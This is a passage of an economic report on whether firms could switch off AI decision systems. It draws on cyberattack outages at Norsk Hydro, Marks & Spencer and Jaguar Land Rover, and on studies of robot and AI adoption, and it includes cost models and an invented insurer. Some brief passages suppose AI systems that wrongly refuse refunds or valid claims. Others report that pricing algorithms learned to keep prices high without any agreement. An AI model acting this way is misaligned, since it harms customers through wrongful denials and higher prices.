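Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 35,000 employees, shut down its whole network on 19 March 2019 after ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) spread through it. Meyer (2019) reported in *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by ‘Extensive Cyber-Attack’* that the company switched to manual operations "as far as possible" the same day. It refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups.

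Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro* reports that most divisions produced close to their normal output, though with labour-intensive workarounds. The exception was Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into parts for carmakers and builders. Two days after the attack it was at half its capacity, according to Insurance Journal's *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack* (2019). After nine days its three main units averaged 80 to 85 per cent, but a fourth, Building Systems, was at only 40 to 50 per cent, Norsk Hydro (2019) announced. By 5 April, 17 days after the attack, Norsk Hydro reported about 90 per cent for the three main units and about 75 per cent for Building Systems.

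Output could have risen because people got better at working by hand or because their computers started working again. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that Hydro had only four working PCs in the United States three weeks after the attack, which suggests the first explanation, at least there.

The same article describes how Hydro's largest aluminium plant, in Cressona, Pennsylvania, kept going. Workers there push hot metal through shaped steel plates called dies. Hydro has more than 50,000 dies, and workers normally use software to find the right one. The workers could still make the parts, but they no longer knew what customers had ordered. Staff phoned customers and asked them to resend their orders by text or to personal e-mail accounts. They printed the orders from old computers the plant had kept in storage, and idle salespeople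 carried the paper to the factory floor.

Some plants also had machines so thoroughly automated that "nobody in the workforce had experience of running them manually", Hydro's communications chief, Halvor Molland, says in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. Retired employees came back and offered to help. At the plant in Magnor, Norway, they printed and sorted orders. Molland would not go as far as the newspapers, which reported that pensioners had saved the company.

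Molland says most of the group had to work as if it had no computers or mobile phones for six to eight weeks. Bloomberg's reporter found things mostly back to normal in September, six months after the attack. Hydro put the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner, roughly £70 million at the time. Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M* gives a preliminary estimate of 300 to 350 million kroner for the first full week, about two-fifths of the total.

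### Marks & Spencer, 2025

The retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) disconnected its warehouse systems after a cyberattack in April 2025 and stopped taking online orders for clothing and home goods, but its shops stayed open. Insurance Journal's *M&S First-Half Profit Hammered by Impact of Cyber Hack* (2025) reports that the suspension lasted seven weeks. Home delivery resumed in June and collection from shops in August.

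Marks & Spencer's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025) reports that online sales of fashion, home and beauty products fell by 42.9 per cent and store sales by 3.4 per cent. If online sales would otherwise have been spread evenly over the half-year, seven weeks without any would explain a fall of only 27 per cent, so online sales in the other 19 weeks must have averaged about 22 per cent less than a year earlier. Reopening the website was therefore only the start of the recovery, and M&S says it took time to get stock flowing smoothly again.

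The food business is a closer parallel to taking back a delegated decision. Before the attack, M&S used an automated system to forecast demand, order food and decide how much each shop should get. Afterwards, staff allocated the stock by hand. Food sales still rose by 7.8 per cent, but the operating margin fell from 5.1 to 2.0 per cent, which M&S blames largely on the extra markdowns and waste caused by manual allocation. The division earned £89 million in the half-year. At the old margin, it would have earned about £227 million on the same sales. The difference of £138 million is an upper limit on what manual allocation cost, because other costs rose too.

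M&S had finished introducing the system only in the previous financial year, so many of its staff had probably worked without it not long before. A firm that had used such a system for ten years might waste more if it failed.

M&S estimated in May that the attack would cost about £300 million. The Independent's *M&S reveals huge cost of cyber-attack which halted online sales* later gave a total of about £136 million and described it as much lower than the estimate, but the smaller figure appears to cover the response to the attack and not the lost trade. M&S's adjusted half-year profit fell by £229 million, and would have fallen by £329 million without a £100 million insurance payment. New taxes and levies account for a little over £50 million of the £329 million. The May estimate therefore looks about right for lost profit. M&S recorded a further £101.6 million of incident costs separately.

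### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped making cars on 1 September 2025 and did not start again for five weeks. The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion, says monitoring group* describes a complete global shutdown. JLR may have been able to build a few cars from paper orders and chosen not to.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that assesses cyberattacks, put the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) hack to the UK at £1.9 billion and counted 5,000 affected businesses, according to Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025). In October 2025 the Centre did not expect a full recovery before January 2026. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reported that JLR bore more than half of the cost, which would be over £950 million.

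These are outsiders' estimates, and JLR declined to comment on the research. The weekly figures also differ widely. The Centre estimated £108 million a week for JLR's British manufacturing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *‘UK’s Most Damaging Cyber Event’*, while Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* cites other analysts' figure of about £50 million.

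JLR's suppliers had working computers and staff who knew their jobs but no customer, and some faced bankruptcy. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support them, and JLR began paying suppliers in advance in October, according to Auto Express.

### The four cases compared

| | Ukrainian distributors | Norsk Hydro | Marks & Spencer | Jaguar Land Rover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm lost | Remote control of substations | Nearly all office computing, including order books | Warehouse systems and online orders | Car production worldwide |
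| Share of work that continued | None for 225,000 customers at first, then all of it | Half in the worst-hit division after two days; nearly all elsewhere | Shops stayed open; no online clothing orders | No car production |
| Time until manual work began | Hours | Less than a day | "Swiftly", according to M&S | No reported manual production |
| Time until normal service | Six hours for customers; over two months for remote control | Mostly normal within six months | About seven weeks for home delivery; over three months for collection | Five weeks to restart; four months or more to recover fully (forecast) |
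| Cost | Not reported | About £70 million | About £300 million in lost profit (estimate) | Over £950 million (estimate) |
| Measured gain by rivals | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Only the six hours in Ukraine measures how long people took to take over the computers' work. The other recovery times mainly show how long the firms took to get their computers back. M&S, for example, never found a way to handle online orders by hand. An insurer planning to revoke its claims system could not use M&S's seven weeks to estimate how long its staff would need to take over, because the computers would not be coming back to decide claims.

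The empty last row matters because all four were unilateral outages, in which competitors could keep working. M&S's food business gained 0.1 percentage points of market share in the 12 weeks to 5 October, though its systems were largely working again by then. Any lasting loss of customers would take longer to show.

### Why some could work by hand

Ukraine's substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, as E&E News reported, so the engineers could operate them by hand when they arrived. Molland says Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" from its machines and learned that it makes sense to put some manual controls back. The insurer's equivalent would be its old rule-based claims program and the forms that went with it, if it has kept them.

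Paper records mattered as much as machinery. A sales manager at Hydro's plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, distrusted the computer system, so every Monday morning he or she printed out all the orders and kept them in a ring binder, which cost almost nothing. After the attack, the plant ran almost normally from the binder, while colleagues elsewhere searched wastepaper baskets for printed customer details. This is only one plant, and the company likes to tell the story, but the sites being compared belonged to the same firm and faced the same attack.

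People also had to know what to do. The Ukrainian crews knew where the substations were and which breakers to look for. Hydro could call on pensioners because it had automated the machines recently enough that people who had run them by hand still lived nearby. A firm can draw on such retirees for perhaps twenty years after it automates a job, and only if they are willing to return.

The work also has to be slow enough for people to keep up. The Ukrainian engineers had to visit about 50 substations, but once they had closed a breaker, electricity flowed without further decisions. SANS's analyst had seen many grid operators lose their control systems without a power cut. Online shopping, by contrast, involves a constant stream of small orders, and somebody must find each one in a warehouse.

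Tolerance for error also seems to matter. M&S could allocate food by hand because rough guesses still fill the shelves, though some food is wasted, but guessing at an online order means sending the customer the wrong shirt. Carmaking is probably closer to the online order, since one missing part can hold up a whole car. Claims fall somewhere in between, because they arrive slowly enough for forty trained assessors to handle 1,000 a day, but a wrong decision may lead to a complaint or a lawsuit. No number of staff could do the work of a bank's card-fraud system by hand, because it has to decide while the customer waits at the till.

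Manual fallbacks are harder to maintain in larger systems. Marty Edwards, who then led the US government's response team for attacks on industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier to keep up in one small region than across several states. SANS also doubted that more heavily automated utilities could have restored large parts of their systems as the Ukrainians did. Cris Thomas of the security company Tenable called it "a step backward" to pursue manual operation at the expense of better defences. He may be right about a utility whose only worry is hackers, but better defences don't help a firm that wants to be able to stop using a system that works as its supplier intended.

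### How far an outage resembles revocation

An attack usually destroys much more than one decision system, so it costs more than revoking that system would. Hydro lost its e-mail and payroll along with its order books, and banks refused to exchange data with it for fear of infection. It paid its 5,000 Brazilian staff by copying the previous month's payroll, which its chief information officer, Jo De Vliegher, estimated was about 90 per cent accurate. An insurer that revoked its claims system would keep its e-mail, payroll and customer records. It would also have time to prepare, whereas the manager at Cressona got only a phone call telling him to print as much as possible before the servers went off.

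Most of Hydro's workers still had their skills during the outage but lacked information, whereas the insurer, after delegating to AI, would have every claim on file but nobody practised in deciding them. The Finnish accountants who had forgotten how to calculate depreciation are therefore a better guide to the loss of skills than Hydro is. The M&S food business is the exception among the cyberattacks, because people there took over the decisions themselves.

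In other respects an outage makes working without the system look easier than it would be permanently. People expect the computers to return, so they put up with conditions for six weeks that they would not accept for good. De Vliegher credited Hydro's recovery to staff who worked overtime and weekends without complaint, and said that in a company without that willingness such an attack is "lethal". If 30 assessors keep up with the claims by working 50 per cent more hours than usual, the insurer needs 45 assessors at normal hours, and a short outage would not reveal the need for the other 15.

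Customers were patient too. Hydro's customers sent their orders again by text message. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) points out that the Ukrainians lost power on an unusually mild December day, in areas used to interruptions. An insurer's customers might forgive late payments caused by a criminal attack but not those caused by a management decision.

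Insurers also covered nearly nine-tenths of the estimated cost of the cyberattack on Hydro, paying 216 million kroner in 2019 and 496 million in 2020, according to BTW Media. A cyberattack policy is unlikely to cover the costs a firm incurs by switching off its own AI system.

Nobody has measured these opposing errors, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out. Individual figures are more useful than the totals because a firm can leave out the cost of rebuilding servers. It can compare the first days of its own revocation drill with Hydro's 50 per cent, or its error costs with M&S's extra waste.

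The best-known cases also mostly involve large organisations that survived. Small firms that close after an attack seldom publish an account of what happened. Even at Hydro, where most divisions kept producing at close to normal levels, some people feared during the worst days that the backlog of orders would put the whole company out of business.

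## Whether the firm would survive switching off

Patient customers and insurance payments helped Norsk Hydro get through its outage, but a firm that switches off its own AI system can't count on either. It has to pay people to make the decisions and still charge prices that customers will accept, perhaps while its rivals keep using AI.

### From higher costs to an empty account

An online clothes shop might use an AI system to decide customers' requests for refunds, replacements and changed deliveries. If people take over, each decision costs more. Answers may take two days instead of two minutes, and overworked staff may refuse refunds they should have granted. The shop can absorb the extra cost, which cuts its profit, or raise its prices. Some customers will leave because of the prices or the slower service. The warehouse rent stays the same, so each remaining customer has to cover more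 of it. Once the shop spends more than it earns, it draws on its reserves, and it fails when they run out.

Six figures are enough for a rough estimate:

| Symbol | Meaning | The shop |
|---|---|---|
| N | Decisions a year that people would take over | 1 million |
| g | Cost gap: how much more each decision costs without the AI | £6 |
| R | Revenue a year | £60 million |
| k | Price sensitivity: percentage of customers lost for each 1 per cent rise in price | 2 |
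| C | Liquid reserves: cash, and anything the firm can quickly turn into cash | £2 million |
| M | Monthly loss after revocation | £250,000 |

The formulas are:

- price rise needed to restore profit = N × g ÷ R
- share of customers lost ≈ price rise × k
- survival horizon = C ÷ M

The shop's extra cost is £6 million a year, a tenth of its revenue, so it would need to raise prices by 10 per cent. It would then lose about 20 per cent of its customers.

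The monthly loss depends on the shop's other costs. Before revocation, it spent £30 million a year on costs that vary with sales, such as stock and postage, and £27 million on fixed costs, which left a profit of £3 million. With prices up by 10 per cent and a fifth of the customers gone, it would take in £52.8 million a year and spend £55.8 million. That is a loss of £250,000 a month, and the reserves would last eight months.

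### Where the estimates go wrong

The first formula gives the right price rise only if every customer stays. Some of the shop's customers leave, so it loses money even after raising prices by the full 10 per cent. A rise of 5 per cent would be slightly better, but the shop would still lose £2.7 million a year. No price would restore its old profit, because with these figures it was already charging the most profitable price before its costs went up.

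The cost gap is also hard to know in advance. It should include the cost of mistakes and delays as well as wages, and it shrinks if people make fewer expensive errors than the AI did. At Marks & Spencer, allocating food by hand cost at most about 3 per cent of the food division's revenue.

The second formula works only for small price changes. With a price sensitivity of 4 and a price rise of 30 per cent, it predicts that the firm will lose 120 per cent of its customers, an impossible result. If each further 1 per cent rise drives away about 4 per cent of the remaining customers, the firm loses 65 per cent. Customers with annual contracts may stay for months and then leave together, and the formula leaves out those who go because of slow service.

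Dividing reserves by the monthly loss assumes that the loss is the same every month. Revocation usually costs most at the start, when the firm is paying recruiters and trainees while the backlog grows. A bank may also withdraw a loan once it sees the losses, and suppliers may demand payment in advance, so the firm can run out of money earlier than calculated. It may also last longer if it finds an investor or sells a building. The formula does not apply if revocation leaves the firm profitable, because the firm's reserves then never run out.

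### One firm or all of them

The shop loses a fifth of its customers because they can buy clothes elsewhere at the old prices. If every clothes shop switched off its AI, prices would rise everywhere, and customers could avoid the increase only by buying fewer clothes.

Suppose the market consists of two identical shops, A and B. If A alone raises its prices by 10 per cent, it loses 20 per cent of its customers. Three-quarters of them go to B and the rest stop buying. If both raise prices by 10 per cent, each loses only 5 per cent. B's fixed costs stay the same in every case, and each shop's annual profit is then:

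| | B keeps its AI | B revokes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its AI** | A: £3 million; B: £3 million | A: £7.5 million; B: −£3 million |
| **A revokes** | A: −£3 million; B: £7.5 million | A: £1.5 million; B: £1.5 million |

If only one shop switches off its AI, it loses £6 million a year in profit and eventually goes bankrupt. If both do, each loses £1.5 million and both survive. Shop A earns more by keeping its AI whether or not shop B keeps its own.

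On the profits in the table alone, the shops have no reason to revoke together, because each earns more when both keep their AI than when both revoke. But suppose the AI systems wrongly refuse so many refunds that each shop using one eventually pays £2 million a year in compensation. If both keep their AI, each then earns £1 million, less than the £1.5 million each would earn if both revoked. A shop that keeps its AI while the other revokes still earns £5.5 million, so neither has a reason to revoke first, and each would be tempted to break an agreement to revoke together.

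Such an agreement might also be illegal, because competition law restricts deals between rivals that raise prices. Collective revocation would therefore usually need a law or an order from a regulator. Even then, prices might not stay up if customers could buy from a foreign shop that still used AI.

### When a firm can afford to revoke alone

In the simplest case, the shop survives switching off the AI because people cost only slightly more than it does. If they cost 30p more per decision, the extra cost is £300,000 a year, or 0.5 per cent of revenue. The shop could pay that out of its £3 million profit without changing its prices.

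Loyal customers help too. With a price sensitivity of 0.5 instead of 2, the shop would lose 5 per cent of its customers after a 10 per cent price rise and still earn £1.5 million a year. It would earn the same under collective revocation, because in both cases few customers go elsewhere.

Some firms operate in protected markets. A water company with a local monopoly will keep nearly all its customers, but it may need the regulator's permission to raise prices. If the regulator refuses, the monopoly does not help the company pay for the extra staff.

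Some buyers may also prefer decisions made by people and pay extra for them. A premium of 10 per cent would cover the shop's extra cost. Few people are likely to pay that for a human decision about a refund on a shirt, but more might for one about a mortgage or a medical treatment. A firm could also serve only the customers who will pay for human decisions and leave the others to its rivals, if it can cut its fixed costs to match its smaller size.

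### What happened to factories without robots

Industrial robots provide the longest record of what happens to firms whose competitors automate. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) used an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. It compared changes at firms that adopted robots with changes at firms that didn't, giving more weight to non-adopters that had resembled adopters beforehand. Robots raised a firm's output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and its employment by about 10 per cent.

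Koch and colleagues estimate that in an industry where robot users made half of all sales, firms without robots had 10 per cent fewer jobs than they would have had if nobody had used robots. Their output fell by even more, and they were more likely to close.

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found a similar pattern among 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but those firms employed a fifth of all manufacturing workers. To separate the effect of competition from industry-wide changes, they compared firms in the same main industry whose other products faced different amounts of competition from robot users. A 10-percentage-point rise in competitors' robot adoption was associated with a 2.5 per cent fall in a firm's employment. Value added, which is roughly sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services, fell by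 2.1 per cent, though the margin of error includes zero.

Acemoglu and colleagues had detailed price data for exporters, and in this group the firms that adopted robots also lowered their prices. This fits the two-shop example, where customers move to the cheaper seller. *Robots and Work* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2025) likewise found that between 2010 and 2022, employment grew at American factories with robots and fell at those without them. Managers seem to respond to this pressure. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which factories began installing or upgrading robots after learning that they were behind their competitors.

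This evidence is historical and concerns robots that weld and lift. A robot is also a large investment, partly wasted if the firm stops using it, whereas many firms rent AI by the month. In a survey of 734 executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was shallow at most firms and consisted mainly of subscriptions. A firm that cancels a subscription has little equipment to write off, and its main loss is likely to be the staff it no longer has.

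### Petrol stations that earned more together

German petrol stations could also lose money by giving up their pricing software, but for a different reason. The firms that used robots took sales from their competitors, while the petrol stations gained most when their competitors used pricing software too. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines the software's effect after it became widely available in 2017.

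Nobody had published a list of the stations that used it. Two of the four researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in a shorter article with the same title how the team used public price data to infer which stations did. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, mostly in mid-2017.

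Stations that adopted the software might have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of the same brand had adopted, assuming that head offices help their stations pay for new technology. By this method, the software raised margins by about 15 per cent on average, but by much less at stations with no local competitor.

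In places with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where all of them had adopted the software than where none had. Harrington (2024) quotes the study's finding that margins in these markets rose only if every station adopted it. Once all had done so, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, which leaves little reason to cut prices.

If two stations each earn a margin of 10 cents a litre without the software, a 40 per cent rise brings it to 14 cents when both use it. If one then goes back to setting prices by hand and margins return to 10 cents, both lose 4 cents a litre, the same as if both had revoked. With the clothes shops, by contrast, the rival gains when one shop revokes. Drivers would pay less for petrol.

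That prediction assumes that stopping use of the software would reverse the effect of starting. Nobody has checked this, and the study only observed stations starting. A station that set its prices by hand beside a rival with fast software might do worse than it did in 2016, when both set them by hand. Even if it earned 10 cents again, it might have agreed to a higher rent in the years when it earned 14.

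### How much AI has changed firms' costs so far

Most recent studies find that AI has had small effects on the average firm, which suggests that many firms could still do without it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that AI chatbots saved Danish workers 3 per cent of their time on average. They found no effect on earnings or hours worked, and could rule out effects larger than 1 per cent. A later version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, again finds no effect two years after ChatGPT's launch, and rules out effects larger than 2 per cent. Employers had reorganised tasks and added new ones, such as overseeing AI, without changing total hours or pay.

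Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed company executives for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. They answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*.

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues report a larger gain, with AI raising output per worker by 4 per cent. They used data on more than 12,000 European and American firms, and predicted each European firm's use of AI from its use by similar American firms. If wages are 30 per cent of a firm's revenue and giving up AI reversed the whole gain, the extra cost would be about 1.2 per cent of revenue. If the firm passed that cost on to customers as price-sensitive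 as the clothes shop's, it would lose about 2.4 per cent of them.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) reports that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of AI spending. Even a cost gap this large can have a small effect on a whole firm, because the price formula multiplies the gap by the number of decisions. If AI makes a task 97 per cent cheaper but the task was only 1 per cent of a firm's costs, the firm saves less than 1 per cent.

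Few firms have handed over much of their work to AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that, in a US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function, and 57 per cent of those used it in three or fewer. Averages across such firms are a poor guide to a firm whose AI makes most of its decisions. They also cover a period that ended almost a year ago, and a firm's position can change quickly if it keeps delegating more work.

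A firm can also gain nothing from AI and still lose by giving it up. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, describes firms that buy the same customer-facing AI as their competitors "defensively", to avoid falling behind. Suppose every clothes shop saves £6 a decision by using AI, and competition forces them all to pass the saving on to customers. Their profits return to their earlier level, so a study of profits would show no benefit. A single shop that gave up its AI would have to pay the extra £6 a decision again while selling at the new, lower prices.

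Some savings do seem to reach customers. Italian firms that use AI expect to raise their prices by less than firms that don't, according to a Bank of Italy study, *The economic impact of artificial intelligence evidence from Italian firms* (2026). But these are only expectations, and the two groups of firms may differ in ways other than AI use.

### Never adopting and giving up

None of the robot or productivity studies directly measures what a firm loses by revoking. They compare firms that adopted a technology with firms that had not. Unlike a firm that adopts the technology and then gives it up, a firm that never adopted it still has its trained staff, its old procedures, and prices that cover the cost of doing the work by hand. The clothes shop has let its refund team go and may have spent its savings on a bigger warehouse. If new recruits cost £10 a decision for the first six months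 instead of the usual £6.50, the shop pays £1.75 million more than a shop with an experienced team would.

Giving up AI can also be easier on a firm than never having adopted it, because the firm may still have reserves it built up or loyal customers it won while using the system.

Adopters are not a random sample either. Koch and colleagues found that Spanish firms with higher output and productivity were more likely to adopt robots. Firms that had adopted by 1998 increased their jobs by more than 50 per cent over the next 18 years, while firms that never adopted cut theirs by more than 20 per cent. Treating that gap as the effect of robots would greatly overestimate what a firm could lose by giving them up. The estimated effect on jobs is about 10 per cent after allowing for earlier differences between the firms, although that estimate covers a shorter period.

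The same problem affects research on AI. Castellacci cites a 2026 study by Calvino and Fontanelli. After they accounted for which kinds of firm adopt AI, firms that developed their own were still more productive, but firms that bought it were not. Selection can also hide a benefit. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that deeper adoption was not consistently associated with higher revenue per employee, and suggests that outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff may find AI more attractive.

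Even a perfect comparison between adopters and non-adopters can overstate what the industry gains from AI. If adopters gain 5 per cent in sales and non-adopters lose 5 per cent to them, the gap is 10 points, although the industry as a whole has gained nothing. A single firm that switched off its AI would move from the first group to the second and could lose the whole 10 points. If all the adopters switched off their AI, none would suffer that loss, because no firm would still be using AI to take sales from the others.

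The closest study of firms that gave up automation is *Industrial Robots and Where to Find Them*, which draws on the same Spanish survey. More than half of the firms that abandoned robots did so within four years of adopting them. They tended to be smaller than firms that kept their robots, and they employed fewer people afterwards, so giving up robots did not generally mean hiring workers to replace them. The study treats quick abandonment as a sign of learning, in which a firm tries robots and finds that they don't suit it. Such firms have the least to lose by giving robots up, so their experience is a poor guide for a firm that has relied on automation for ten years and is doing well.

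Italy's ChatGPT ban took away the choice of whether to switch off. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compares financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies and could still use ChatGPT. During the ban, the Italian analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts. This is close to unilateral revocation, since one group of competitors lost a tool that the other kept. But the test was brief and early, as it was for the programmers.

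### Why a profitable firm may leave its AI alone

A firm that could survive revocation may still decide against it. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in the management journal *Strategy Science*, models this choice. Each firm's AI picks a way of doing business from a catalogue, observes the result, and updates its forecasts. Because it learns only about the options it tries, its forecasts eventually become almost perfect for what the firm actually does but may remain wrong about the other options.

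In the paper's example, two firms decide how much to produce. The market price is 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If both produce 22.5 units, each earns about 1,013. If both produce 30, each earns 900. A firm that moved alone from 22.5 to 30 would earn 1,125, at least until its rival reacted. But each firm's AI starts with a forecast of 837 for producing 22.5 and 778 for producing 30, so it chooses 22.5. Because the results beat its forecast, it never tries 30 and never corrects the low forecast for 30. Both firms earn high profits without agreeing to. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys experiments in which pricing programs also learned to keep prices high. One explanation it gives is that the programs explore too little.

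A manager can break the pattern by searching for a way of doing business that is not in the catalogue. She will do so only if

η·δ^d·(2ω − 1)·s/(1 − δ) > K + φ + η·(1 − δ^d)·V.

The left side shows what she hopes to gain. The chance that the search succeeds is η, the yearly saving if it does is s, and δ is what £1 next year is worth today. The market takes d years to settle again, and ω is the chance that it returns to comfortable profits instead of a price war. The right side shows the cost of the search (K), the expected cost of disruption and retaliation by rivals (φ), and the profits she forgoes while the market settles, which depend on V, the value of carrying on as before.

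Suppose η = 0.5, δ = 0.9, d = 1, ω = 0.75 and s = £1 million. The expected gain is £2.25 million. If carrying on is worth £100 million, the forgone profits would be £5 million, and she would refuse even if the search were free. If carrying on is worth only £20 million, the forgone profits would be £1 million, and she would go ahead as long as the other costs were below £1.25 million. She therefore has less reason to interfere the better the AI has done. Firms that can borrow cheaply are more willing to act because they can wait longer for the benefit.

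The formula is rough. It assumes that the firm earns nothing while the market settles after a successful search, which exaggerates the cost of acting. It also understates the risk of a price war, because it subtracts only the hoped-for saving even though the paper describes profits falling almost to zero.

The manager in the model adds an option for the AI to consider rather than switching it off. Revocation is a similar choice, however, because the firm gives up a known profit for an uncertain benefit after a period of disruption. After a few years of using AI, the firm may also have no recent figures for how it would do without it. A revocation drill can supply some of these figures at a small fraction of V.

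### Measuring the economic layer

The firm can get most of the information it needs from its accounts and a revocation drill. The survival horizon in this table comes from a monthly forecast instead of the simple formula.

| Measure | How to obtain it | The shop |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost as a share of revenue | Cost per decision in a drill, including errors and delays, minus the AI's cost; multiply by N and divide by R | 10% |
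| Price sensitivity | Raise prices for some customers or products and compare sales with the rest | 2 |
| Yearly profit after reversion | Forecast for a normal year with trained staff and the new prices | −£3 million |
| Survival horizon | Month-by-month cash forecast | 4.4 months |

The forecast assumes that the shop spends £600,000 on recruitment and training at the start, then loses £350,000 in each of the first three months, while staff are still slow. The remaining £350,000 lasts about six more weeks at the later loss of £250,000 a month, so the shop runs out of money after about four and a half months, compared with eight under the simple formula.

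A price test measures how sensitive the shop is to revoking alone, because its competitors don't change their prices during the test. To estimate what would happen if everybody revoked, the shop needs a record of how total sales responded to a past event that raised costs across the industry, such as a new tax or a jump in the price of cotton.

Profit after reversion matters as much as the survival horizon. A firm that will be profitable again once its new staff are trained needs only enough money to last until then, which a loan may provide. The clothes shop would still lose £3 million a year with a fully trained team, so larger reserves would only postpone its failure.

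The shop could instead reduce the number of decisions people make. If a simple rule, such as refunding any item under £20 without question, settled 700,000 of the million requests at almost no cost, people would decide the other 300,000. The extra cost would fall to £1.8 million a year. The shop could then keep its old prices and still make £1.2 million, minus any refunds that a person or the AI would have refused.

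## Combining the layers into one measurement

A board asking whether the firm could take back claims decisions from its AI wants one answer, but the four layers produce a dozen measurements. The obvious shortcut is to score each layer out of 100 and average the scores.

### Why an average misleads

Reversion needs all four layers at once, so a perfect contract cannot offset having no staff. An insurer with a perfect contract (100), a perfect off switch (100), sound finances (80) and no assessors (0) would have a fairly high average of 70, even though it couldn't decide any claims by hand.

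The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that the weights in an average determine how much of one part makes up for a lack of another, even though people usually choose them to express how important each part is. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises low scores more heavily and gives this insurer 0. But if the insurer had just enough staff to score 16, its geometric mean would rise to 60. The handbook describes both methods as unsuitable where a gain in one area cannot compensate for a loss in another.

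A profile avoids this by listing each layer's result separately, with a pass mark for each. A firm that misses any pass mark fails overall.

Averages can mislead within a layer too. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a protocol for deciding which jobs a bank should automate. A job must score below 0.70 on each of four risks. In one of their examples, a loan-approval job has no manual fallback and three other automated systems depend on it, yet it passes on resilience risk with a score of 0.61. It passes because the score is a weighted average, and the missing fallback is only one of several items in it. Pass marks should therefore apply to individual measurements, such as the manual capacity share.

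The same protocol gives a good reason not to rely on separate pass marks alone. A job that scores 0.65 on every risk passes all four gates, although its combined risk may be too high. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues therefore add a final check, a weighted average that must stay below 0.60. Small weaknesses in a firm's layers can also combine into a large one. If each of four layers has an 80 per cent chance of holding when needed, and the chances are independent, all four hold only 41 per cent of the time. But the weights come from a consensus within Santander's AI laboratory, and changing them can change the decisions that depend on the final check. A drill that tests several layers together is a better way to catch combined weaknesses, because nobody has to choose weights.

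### One insurer from start to finish

Calder, an invented insurer, has delegated most of its claims decisions to AI but kept some of its assessors.

| | Calder |
|---|---|
| Claims received | 50,000 a month |
| Claims the AI decides | 42,000 a month |
| Claims 40 assessors decide | 8,000 a month (200 each) |
| Cost of a decision | £30 by a person, £4 by the AI |
| Revenue | £25 million a month |
| Profit | £1.25 million a month |
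| Notice to the AI supplier | 3 months |
| New assessors it can hire | 30 a month |
| Training | 3 months each |
| Cost of hiring and training | £26,000 a head |

The assessors can handle 8,000 of the 50,000 claims, so the manual capacity share is 16 per cent. Calder needs 210 more assessors to take over the other 42,000, and hiring and training them costs £5.46 million.

Adding up every delay would give 13 months: three of notice, seven of recruitment and three of training. But the notice period runs in parallel with recruitment, because Calder can write to its supplier and advertise the jobs on the same day. Each recruit has to be hired before being trained, but the groups overlap, so the first 30 are learning while Calder looks for the next 30. The last group starts six months after the decision and qualifies three months later, which makes the reversion time nine months. In general,

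reversion time = the longer of the notice period and (H ÷ h − 1) + t,

where H is the number of recruits needed, h the number hired each month and t the months of training, with H ÷ h rounded up.

The formula assumes that the first 30 recruits start on the day of the decision, which is optimistic because most candidates have to give notice to their current employers. Each month of delay adds a month to the reversion time and leaves another 42,000 claims that people cannot decide.

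No recruit qualifies during the first three months, so the staff fall short by 42,000 claims a month. From the fourth month, the shortfall shrinks by 6,000 a month. Over the nine months, the shortfall totals 252,000 claims, which must either wait or go to the AI system that Calder is removing.

| How the AI goes | Claims the AI still decides | Claims that wait |
|---|---|---|
| Calder keeps it until the last recruits qualify | 252,000 | 0 |
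| The supplier withdraws it with three months' notice | 126,000 | 126,000 |
| A government withdraws it overnight | 0 | 252,000 |

Calder can arrange the first case by giving notice six months after it starts recruiting. That works well if Calder is leaving because of the price, but if it is leaving because the AI refuses valid claims, the same system would decide another 252,000 claims.

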